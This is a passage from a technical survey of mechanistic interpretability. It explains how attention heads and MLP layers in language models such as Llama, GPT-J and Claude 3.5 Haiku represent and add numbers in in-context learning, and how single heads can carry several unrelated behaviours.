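The 79% result shows that the outputs of three heads contain enough information about $k$ for most answers. Ablating the same heads in normal prompts with five examples cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, so the model relies on them heavily. But 43% is still far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing one of 30 values of $k$, so either information about $k$ also reaches the last token by other routes, or other heads take over, as the backup name movers did.

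### Six numbers for one k

Each head's output passes through a value vector of 128 numbers, but the information about $k$ takes up far fewer dimensions. Hu and colleagues applied PCA to a head's 30 averages, one for each $k$, and found that six directions captured 97% of the variance. When they kept just those six directions in each of the three heads, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

Tasks that differ in more than one number seem to need more dimensions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested several relations between words in Llama-3-8B. Patching 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy that the model lost when they corrupted the examples, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. This count is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, which describes single heads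 rather than the whole stream.

In the add-$k$ heads, the coordinates along the six directions rose and fell as $k$ increased. Hu and colleagues found that linear combinations of these coordinates closely matched six waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it depends only on the units digit of $k$. The same is true of periods 2 and 5, because both divide 10. The waves with periods 25 and 50 change slowly and indicate roughly how large $k$ is.

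For $k = 17$, a wave with period 5 has completed three full turns and two fifths of another. Two fifths of a turn is 144 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.81. The table gives the full code for 17 and three other numbers. It uses plain cosines and one sine, whereas the fitted waves start at different points.

| Wave | $k=17$ | $k=7$ | $k=27$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
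| Period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Period 10, cosine | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| Period 10, sine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.59 |
| Period 25 | −0.43 | −0.19 | 0.88 | −0.64 |
| Period 50 | −0.54 | 0.64 | −0.97 | −0.43 |

The first four numbers are identical for 7, 17 and 27, so only the last two distinguish them. From 16 to 17, the long waves change by only 0.1 to 0.2, but the short ones change by 0.4 to 2. The short waves therefore distinguish neighbouring numbers, as the faster circles did for the boundary heads. Successor heads also use features that depend on the remainder after division by 10.

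To test whether the waves have these roles, Hu and colleagues kept or removed parts of a head's output. When they kept only the four units directions, the model usually got the units digit right, even if the whole answer was wrong. Wrong units digits accounted for almost all the errors when they removed those directions. Similar tests supported the role of the two magnitude directions, although the evidence was slightly weaker for L13H6.

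Removing the period-2 direction made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because even a random guess gets odd or even right half the time. Another possible reason is that the period-10 waves also distinguish odd from even numbers. For the longest period, 50, the fit shows a smooth curve but not a cycle, because $k$ never exceeded 30 and the wave could not repeat.

### What each example contributes

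A head's output at the last token is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the part of it that concerns $k$ splits into one contribution per token:

$$A_{t,s}\, P\, W_O W_V\, r_s$$

This is one term of the head equation, except that $P$ keeps only the head's six directions. The residual-stream vector is written $r_s$ here because $x$ and $y$ stand for the two numbers in an example. Both the attention weight and the size of the remaining product were largest at the answer tokens, such as "20" in "3→20".

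To find out what those tokens contribute, Hu and colleagues wrote prompts in which the examples followed different rules, such as "3→20" and "10→15". They compared the content at each answer token with the head's average for every $k$. In a randomly chosen prompt, the best match for an example "$x$→$y$" was consistently the average for $k = y-x$. The token "20" after "3→" would therefore contribute a vector for 17, although 17 does not appear in the example.

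When all five examples follow the same rule, their contributions are not independent. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the vector at each answer token pointed in the direction for the right $k$, then correlated these strengths between examples over 100 prompts. Most of the correlations were negative. For L15H2, the negative correlations among the ten pairs of examples added up to −2.01 on average, and the positive ones to 0.27. The total of −1.74 is strongly negative, because the correlations among five quantities cannot add up to less than −2.5 (the variance of the quantities' sum would then be negative).

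Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples compensate for an error in the signal from an earlier one. The order is at least plausible, since an earlier token can't attend to a later one. But a correlation between strengths does not show that the later example responds to an error. The later example might contribute less because the earlier ones have already made $k$ clear. A more direct test would insert the signal for a wrong number at one example and check whether the later examples counteract it. The study did not include such an intervention.

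### Subtraction before the heads, addition after them

The outputs of these three heads do not depend on the number that the model has to add to, so "addition heads" would be a misleading name. Each average covers prompts whose last number runs from 1 to 100, so it contains nothing specific to 25 or 60. The same vector for 17 can lead the model to answer 42 after "25→" and 77 after "60→". The addition must therefore happen after the vector enters the residual stream. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, and traced the addition of two given numbers to the MLP in layer 18, shortly after the layers that contain the add-$k$ heads.

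The subtraction, in contrast, seems to happen before the heads read the answer tokens. Suppose the residual stream at "20" contained separate periodic codes for 3 and 20. To produce the code for 17, the head would have to multiply terms for $y$ by terms for $x$, as in the cosine formula for the boundary heads. The OV circuit cannot multiply them because it is linear. A boundary head gets such products from its QK circuit, but Hu and colleagues found the match with $y-x$ in the content alone, before it is multiplied by the attention weight. So earlier layers must have combined the two numbers, at least for the units digit. The argument is weaker for magnitude, because a linear map could subtract two numbers stored on a straight scale. Hu and colleagues did not trace which components combine the numbers.

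In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) did find an earlier step in a similar task. They gave Gemma-2 9B examples of "off-by-one" addition, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. At each answer token, a group of heads attended to the equals sign before it, where the model had presumably been about to predict the ordinary sum. Path patching showed that these heads wrote to the values of six heads in later layers. Those six heads attended from the last equals sign to the earlier answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the first group records the mismatch between the expected and actual answers, and that the six heads carry the resulting "+1".

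Replacing the outputs of the six heads with their outputs on ordinary sums reduced accuracy on the off-by-one task from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. These heads carried different pieces of the rule. L39H7 raised the score of the next digit up, while L32H1 raised the scores of all larger digits. The add-$k$ heads, by contrast, use similar codes for the entire number.

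The heads also come later in the model than most function-vector heads. In Llama-2 7B, Ye and colleagues found the corresponding heads in layers 29 to 31, and none were among those Todd and colleagues had identified in the same model. Ye and colleagues suggest that late heads are involved because the model has to work out the ordinary sum before changing it.

### A weaker match in Qwen-2.5

Hu and colleagues repeated the add-$k$ study on three more models. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, three heads in layer 14 did most of the computation and had waves with the same periods. In the base version, the output of L14H1 alone, multiplied by five, gave 95% accuracy on prompts without examples, while the full model reached 64% with five examples. The test therefore measures how much usable information a head's output contains, not how much the model's normal performance depends on that head.

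Qwen-2.5-7B matched less well. It got 91% of the answers right with five examples, but without examples, the best weighted sum of all its heads reached only 61%, and the three strongest heads together reached 29%. Only one of the three, L21H0, had a clear periodic code. The outputs of the other two changed abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. All three heads still drew most of their information from the answer tokens, but the best match was sometimes $y-x$ plus or minus 10 or 20. The negative correlations between examples were clear only in L21H0, and in L21H2 the positive ones were much larger.

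Hu and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer causes the difference. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas the Llama models represent every number below 100 as one token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) indirectly supports this explanation, finding that the tokenizer determines whether periodic codes emerge in models trained from scratch on addition. Both families may therefore gather $k$ at the answer tokens, but the six-wave code is better established for Llama.

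### How examples combine

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally how a model combines several examples into one function vector. It reports that Gemma-2 2B does this in two steps. In the lower layers, each example's representation takes in information from the examples before it. In the higher layers, heads collect these representations at the last token.

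In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) (not the group behind the indirect object circuit) split function vectors into contributions from single examples. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only one example and the final input, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They then approximated the vector for the full prompt as

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

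where $v_i$ is the vector from example $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight for its position, the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the approximation and the actual vector was at least 0.925. Inserting the approximation into prompts without examples also recovered most of the actual vector's effect.

This result follows partly from the head equation, since a head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that vectors from isolated examples would combine so well with fixed weights. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the related proposal that a task vector acts like a single example that is a linear combination of the originals. They predicted that such a vector would fail for high-rank mappings, and experiments on language models confirmed this.

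The fitted weights changed when Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from exchanging information. To see what the exchange does, they mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones. In a past-tense task, "put→put" would be ambiguous because it also fits the rule "copy the word". In one task with ten mixed examples, 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples went to the clear ones when the examples could not exchange information, and 61% when they could.

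Exchange between examples could improve the function vector in two ways. It can change the queries and keys (routing) or the values. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking queries and keys from a run with or without the exchange and, independently, values from either run. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy that the resulting vector achieves, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the run with exchange and 0 if not, and $b$ is the same for the values. The average gain from routing is

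$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and the gain from values, $\phi_V$, has the same form with the two roles swapped. As an invented example, let accuracy be 40% with neither change, 60% with new routing, 45% with new values and 70% with both. Routing then accounts for 22.5 of the 30 points gained, and values for 7.5.

In the Gemma and Llama models that Wang and colleagues tested, routing usually gave a larger and more consistently positive gain than changes to the values, which sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

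This result is consistent with the finding that the values at the answer tokens contain $y-x$, because the model can compute that difference within a single example, and the comparison covers only what examples add to one another. The result is relevant to self-correction, which would work by changing the content at the answer tokens, the less reliable of the two routes. But the tasks were mappings such as country to capital, so the result may not apply to arithmetic.

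*ICL-R* (2026) splits the effect of examples differently, in models that process images as well as text. It divides the difference between head outputs with and without examples into four parts. Changed attention to the final input accounts for 29.2% of the total size, changed values for 25.7%, information read directly from the examples for 25.1%, and the interaction between changed attention and changed values for 20.0%. These figures measure how much each part changes the output, and a large change may not improve the answers, which is what Wang and colleagues measured.

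## Whether heads calculate or only carry information

In the add-*k* task, heads gathered a number and a later MLP layer probably did the adding. One could therefore object to describing heads as computations, since perhaps they only carry information to the position where it is used, and the MLP layers calculate. The head equation gives this objection some support, because a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear.

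Experiments on arithmetic support it too. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched single components of Llama-3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The MLP layers had larger effects than the heads. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information to the last position from the position of a number or the operator. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, where the circuit consisted entirely of MLP layers. *All for One* (2025) reports an experiment in which other tokens could pass information to the last token only in a few middle layers, and all later computation had to happen at the last token. Models still did well on many mental arithmetic tasks.

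### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, followed the numbers through GPT-J in more detail. They used every sum $a+b$ with both numbers between 0 and 99, of which the model got 80.5% right. They found that the residual stream at a number's token is approximately a linear function of

$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big) \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

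This is one straight direction plus four circles, for nine entries in all. With a single circle, the points would form an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the vector for the right one. At the best layer, the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, the first nine PCA directions by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information about the number that the model uses.

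The circles matter for the dispute because a head with a fixed pattern could add two numbers if numbers lay along a straight line. It would attend equally to both and output half their sum. But the line would have to be very precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

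### Sorting the heads in GPT-J

GPT-J has 448 heads. Patching the 17 most important ones together restored 80% of the effect of patching them all, and the researchers rounded the set up to 20 heads, which restored 83.9%. They then sorted these heads by what they write and where it goes. Let TE be a head's total effect on the answer and DE the part that reaches the logits directly. Let $E$ be the effect that remains when a combination of helices replaces the head's real output. The two scores are

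$$c_{a,b} = \Big(1-\frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}\Big)\frac{E(a,b)}{E(a,b,a+b)}, \qquad c_{a+b} = \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}\cdot\frac{E(a+b)}{E(a,b,a+b)}$$

Suppose 10% of a head's effect is direct, and the helices for $a$ and $b$ alone reproduce 90% of what all three helices reproduce. The head's first score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which marks it as a head that carries $a$ and $b$. The researchers classed the four heads with the least clear scores as mixed.

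| Type | Number | Layers | Attends to | Writes helices for | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ heads | 11 | mostly 9–14 | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | later MLP layers |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | $a$, $b$ and the last token | $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ | later MLP layers |
| $a+b$ heads | 5 | mostly 24–26 | the last token | $a+b$ | the logits |

Replacing the outputs of all 20 heads with fitted helices of the appropriate type preserved almost 80% of their effect. Path patching showed that the $a+b$ heads get their input mainly from earlier MLP layers, so the sum they write is copied from a layer that had already computed it.

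The MLP layers change roles at about layer 19. From layer 14 to layer 18, their outputs match the helix for $a+b$ increasingly closely, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, more of their effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier layers build the sum and the later ones turn it into an answer.

The scores could fail to identify a head that calculates, because a head that worked out $a+b$ and passed it to later MLP layers would score low on both measures and be classed as mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the four mixed heads may help to create the sum. However, these heads also receive input from earlier MLP layers, so they may only be passing on a partial result. The researchers also could not isolate the step in which the MLP layers combine the two helices. They expect it to use trigonometric identities,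 as an earlier study of a much smaller model had proposed.

### How attention can multiply

That earlier study provides the best-known case of heads that calculate. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and four heads on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, like the hours on a clock. The limit was 113. The model represented each number by the sines and cosines of angles $wa$, for five values of $w$. To get the same representation of the sum, it needs

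$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Both right-hand sides multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. A head with a fixed attention pattern can only add a function of $a$ to a function of $b$. But if the attention weight depends on one number and the value depends on the other, the head multiplies the weight by the value.

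In this model, the heads read $a$ and $b$ from the equals sign and give almost no attention to the equals sign itself. The weights on $a$ and $b$ therefore add up to about one. Apart from a shift in the starting point of the wave, Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on $a$ is roughly

$$A_a = \tfrac12 + \gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, and the weight on $b$ is $1 - A_a$. Suppose one entry of the head's output is the weighted average of $\sin wa$ and $\sin wb$. It equals

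$$\tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) + \gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

Multiplying out the last part gives two terms that involve both numbers, $-\gamma\cos wa\sin wb$ and $-\gamma\sin wa\cos wb$, which add up to $-\gamma\sin w(a+b)$. Every other term depends on $a$ alone or $b$ alone. The head's output therefore contains the sine of the sum, mixed with terms that later layers have to cancel or ignore.

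The table shows the effect on a 12-hour clock, where $w$ is 30 degrees, with $\gamma = 0.25$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Weight on $a$ | Output | Output with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, raising $a$ from 0 to 3 adds 0.50 to the output whatever $b$ is. With the varying weights, the same increase adds 0.25 when $b$ is 0 and 0.75 when $b$ is 3, a difference that no head with a fixed pattern could produce.

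Two of the four heads worked this way, each with a single value of $w$ in both its pattern and its OV circuit. The formula for the weights explained 99% of their variance. Softmax was nearly linear over the range of scores in this model, and replacing it with a straight line slightly reduced the model's error. The other two heads had opposite patterns and almost identical OV circuits, so the varying parts of their weights cancelled and they only amplified the representations of $a$ and $b$. The two multiplying heads covered only two of the five values of $w$, so the MLP layer had to form the products for the other three.

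### Adding without products from attention

A network can also do modular addition without any multiplication in its heads. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method based on products the "Clock" algorithm and describes an alternative, the "Pizza" algorithm, which only averages the two points. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out how this works in small transformers with constant attention. The average of the two cosines is

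$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

and the average of the sines has the same form, with a sine as the last factor. The averaged point therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP layer doubles that angle. The method has a weak spot. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the model has to rely on its other values of $w$.

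A model with learnable attention could use either method. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of networks and found that those with learnable attention closely resembled those with constant attention. In both, the input to each neuron was approximately a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. In the examples they plotted, which included a published "Clock" model, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, as expected from averaging. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that both kinds of model use the same method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

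These results do not rule out the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because a head can write a small product alongside a larger sum. But the results make it doubtful that such networks depend on the products. When Nanda and colleagues removed the heads' outputs, the model did much worse than chance, but this also removed the numbers $a$ and $b$. A better test would keep the values and hold the attention weights constant.

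### Retrieving first, adding afterwards

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) in effect ran such a test on a different small model. They trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", with addition modulo 59. The model has to find that *b* is 17, then add 19 to get 36.

The heads find the numbers to add. In the first layer, each assigned number receives information about the variable before it, and the equals sign receives information about the two items to add. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers assigned to those variables, much as an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

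The MLP layer after the second head does the addition. Linear probes could not predict the model's answer before this layer but could after it. The researchers then bypassed attention by passing each of the two numbers through the second head's OV circuit, summing the outputs with equal weights and feeding the sum to the MLP layer. This gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs, so the addition did not depend on any product of attention weights and values.

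The head still does more than copy. Its QK circuit compares the variable in the problem with the variable attached to each number and gives the highest score when they match, which is a small computation, though not an arithmetic one. Exoo and colleagues simplified the architecture, for instance by removing the first MLP layer, so a full-sized model might divide the work differently.

### Heuristics or trigonometry

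Researchers also disagree about how the MLP layers calculate. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one that finds evidence of algorithms and one that finds a "bag of heuristics", Nikankin and colleagues' term for a large collection of simple rules.

Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, separately for each arithmetic operation, and matched 91% of them to recognisable rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others depend on only one of the numbers in the problem, for example on whether the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of suitable answers, and the right answer gets the highest logit because neurons for many different rules raise it. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applies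 fell by 29% on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems.

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for every tenth sum follows a rule about the units digit, and its activity is also a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as waves with the periods of the helix. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves and all other neurons with their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that cluster by period.

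The accounts differ more on whether the rules form a procedure the model can reuse. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons also add months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the result from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The patch often worked even when the model had answered the month question wrongly. For "twenty months after October", the model could reach the correct sum of 30 and still fail to convert it to a month.

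This reuse favours a shared procedure for addition over separate rules for each task. But Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves tenfold to change the model's answers with the waves alone, so the waves may not be the whole mechanism. The helix for $a+b$ also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the reason is Llama's MLP layers, which multiply pairs of numbers computed from the same input and so can form products more directly. The heuristics account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to that operation.

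According to both accounts, the heads don't do the addition. When Feucht and colleagues changed either input separately just before the MLP in layer 18, the model gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, changing the inputs separately no longer worked reliably, but they could change the result directly.

### When a head computes a quantity

To say that a head computes a quantity, researchers need to show three things:

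1. The quantity is not already in the head's inputs in a usable form.
2. It is present in the head's output.
3. Later parts of the model use it.

The words "in a usable form" are necessary because $a$ and $b$ together always determine $a+b$. A reasonable test is whether a linear map could extract the quantity from the head's inputs, since every layer begins by applying one. The test has to cover all the positions the head reads, because a quantity that no single position contains may still be a simple sum across them.

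Studies often skip the first requirement. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition and then filtered the outputs of its layers. Removing the short waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 78.4%, while removing them from the MLP layers reduced it only to 98.1%. For the long waves, the MLP layers mattered much more. They conclude that attention layers mainly do the modular part of the addition, such as working out whether the answer is even, and MLP layers estimate its size. The results show that the model uses the short waves that the attention layers write, but not that those layers calculated them, because heads can copy a result from an earlier MLP layer, as the $a+b$ heads in GPT-J do.

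Ablating a whole head also doesn't show whether it calculates or only carries information. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers and assigned one of its three heads the job of adding each pair of digits. Ablating this head raised the loss on problems without a carry from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. But a head that only carried the two digits to the MLP layer would be just as important. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) similarly uses attention patterns and head ablations to assign parts of multiplication to heads.

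A head can also write the answer even when the model can answer correctly without that head. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two late heads in an arithmetic task, L26H3 and L28H18. Converting their outputs into vocabulary scores placed the right answer among the top three tokens 39% and 46% of the time, respectively. Both heads attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%.

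A head that adds nothing directly to the logits can still affect the output, so dismissing it for that reason is the opposite mistake. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined why models choose the wrong sign in mathematics problems. Ablating some late heads in a Gemma model changed the choice of sign, even though those heads had no direct effect on it, because they acted through later MLP layers.

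The multiplying heads in the modular addition model meet the first two requirements, but it is uncertain whether the model depends on their products. The add-*k* heads fail the first requirement, at least for the units digit, because earlier layers have already done the subtraction. The case for calculation is strongest for the boundary heads, because no fixed linear map of the character count and the line width could produce the peak in their output, and the model uses that output.

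## One head with several jobs

Researchers named successor heads and boundary heads by studying them on text chosen to bring out one behaviour. The same head may do something else on other text. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated behaviours, and monosemantic if it has only one. Kamath and colleagues label each head in their diagrams by its role on a single prompt, and they do not expect that to be its only role on a wider range of text.

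### Three behaviours in a line-width head

One of the clearest examples is a head from the line-breaking circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to compute the width of earlier lines. Luger and colleagues examined this line-width head with HeadVis, an interactive tool that displays a head's attention across a large sample of text. They found that the head has two other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Current token | Attended token | Example |
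|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | a newline | an earlier newline | |
| Years | the last three digits of a year | the "1" before them | "776" to "1" in 1776 |
| Long words | a later piece of a word | an earlier piece | "ability" to "interpret" |

The second and third behaviours occur because the tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens and long words into several. Luger and colleagues browsed examples and found few outside the three behaviours, but they did not publish a count.

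The head's behaviour on years and on long words could still be the same, since in both cases it links a later piece of a split item to an earlier one. Its matrices can also map tokens that look different to a reader to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues therefore examined the vectors. They selected the pairs of current and attended tokens for which the head's output was largest, and collected the query, the key and the attended token's contribution to the output for each pair. They ran PCA separately on the queries, keys and outputs, and coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens. The PCA had not used these rules.

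In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few principal components. The query clusters suggest that the head looks for something different at a newline than at the end of a year or a word. The key clusters suggest that it distinguishes three kinds of target. The output clusters suggest that it writes something different for each behaviour, and later layers could use this difference to separate them.

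These clusters do not prove that the head has three mechanisms, since directions with high variance may not affect the attention score. Newlines, digits and pieces of words already have very different vectors before they reach the head, so a head with one broad rule might preserve those differences without using them.

Other evidence supports a separate mechanism for years. QK attribution on individual examples paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the particular three-digit ending. The head also attends strongly only for years up to 1986, which a general rule for joining split items would not predict.

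Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They propose a more direct test but have not carried it out. The test is to look for weights for three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

A simplified version shows how one QK circuit can contain three rules. Suppose the attention score is a sum of three parts:

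$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (q_i\cdot x_t)(k_i\cdot x_s)$$

The dot product $q_1 \cdot x_t$ is large when the current token is a newline, $q_2 \cdot x_t$ when it ends a year, and $q_3 \cdot x_t$ when it is a later piece of a word. Each $k_i$ has a large dot product with the tokens that the matching behaviour attends to. At "776", only $q_2 \cdot x_t$ is large, so the other two parts add almost nothing to any score and the head attends to the "1". The current token determines which behaviour occurs, and the three rarely compete for the same attention.

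Even in this simplified case, dividing up the score isn't enough to split the head, because each new head would have its own softmax, whose weights must sum to one at every position. At "776", the new line-width head would score every position near zero and spread its attention evenly over all of them, which would add an unwanted average to the residual stream. It would need an attention sink to stay inactive.

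### Polysemantic heads without superposition

Neurons in MLP layers are often polysemantic too, but a neuron writes along only one direction, $w$. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on both legal text and recipes. It adds $2w$ to the residual stream in both cases, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. Features that share neurons in this way, so that only a combination of neurons identifies each one, are in superposition.

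A head can write along as many directions as its value vector has entries. If the value vector has two entries, the head might produce (2, 0) when it measures a line and (0, 2) when it joins a year. The output matrix sends the two entries to different directions in the residual stream, so a later layer can read one and ignore the other without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition.

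The researchers have not determined whether the line-width head involves superposition. Its outputs form separate clusters, as one would expect without superposition. But if other heads write along the same directions, later layers may have to combine the outputs of several heads to tell the behaviours apart.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies how heads divide work in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden processes generate each sequence, and the model tracks each process in its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. Some heads served a single process, but others contributed to several. The task constrains only the total that all the heads write into each part of the stream, so the heads can divide the work in many ways. The division depended partly on how many heads the model had.

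### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found another kind of head when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". A fairly small group of heads attended from the end of the prompt to the tokens of the correct option. Their keys contained a "correct answer" feature, which matched a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" feature also matched the query's bias, a constant that is part of every query, so the heads always had some tendency to attend to correct answers.

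Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads in HeadVis. Its most strongly activating examples contained no multiple-choice questions, which did not surprise them, because such questions are a small part of the data and a model is unlikely to devote a whole head to them. PCA did not help identify the head's other behaviour, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud, which could come from a single broad behaviour or from many overlapping ones.

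Attribution on individual examples was more informative. The examples included a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied content stored at the attended token, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched a key feature that marks some content as relevant with a query feature that indicates the model is about to produce that content.

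The specific features differed each time, however. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one general rule, or many separate rules that look similar to a person reading the feature descriptions.

Luger and colleagues compared features after passing them through the head's key matrix, $W_K$. For the "correct answer" feature $f$ and every other feature $f_j$, they calculated the cosine similarity between $W_K f$ and $W_K f_j$. If the matrix maps two features to nearly the same key, any query that matches one also matches the other.

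The features most similar to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content, which were also active in texts other than multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, these features are nearly perpendicular to one another. The key matrix can map them to similar vectors because it discards most directions. For example, the vectors (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but a matrix that keeps just the last entry maps both of them to 1. Luger and colleagues found the same pattern on the query side.

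They also ran this analysis on the line-width head. In its weights, the features most strongly related to a years feature were all about years. If the head followed a general rule for joining split items, features for pieces of words should have appeared too, so this is further evidence that the years behaviour is separate.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They analyzed only a handful of examples, and the description "copies content marked as relevant" is too loose to test because it could fit many behaviors. With a more precise description, they could check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

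Comparing features has a similar weakness. The dictionary contains 10 million features, and a key vector has far fewer dimensions, so some features will be close to "correct answer" by chance. The evidence is that the closest features have related meanings, and a person has to judge whether they do.

*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* uses tests of Llama 3 models to dispute the original account of how models answer multiple-choice questions. It considers only the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer. The paper acknowledges that this analysis would miss a circuit that uses "correct answer" features if the circuit worked indirectly or through the same heads. It did not test Claude, so its results do not contradict the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they make those findings less likely to apply to models in general.

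### One broad job or several narrow ones

The number of jobs a head has depends partly on how broadly researchers describe them. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives an example in which the jobs are exactly known. The researchers copied the weights of a small addition-only model into a slightly larger one, then trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. In one such model, the copied weights included 48 useful units, each usually a head or an MLP layer at a particular token position.

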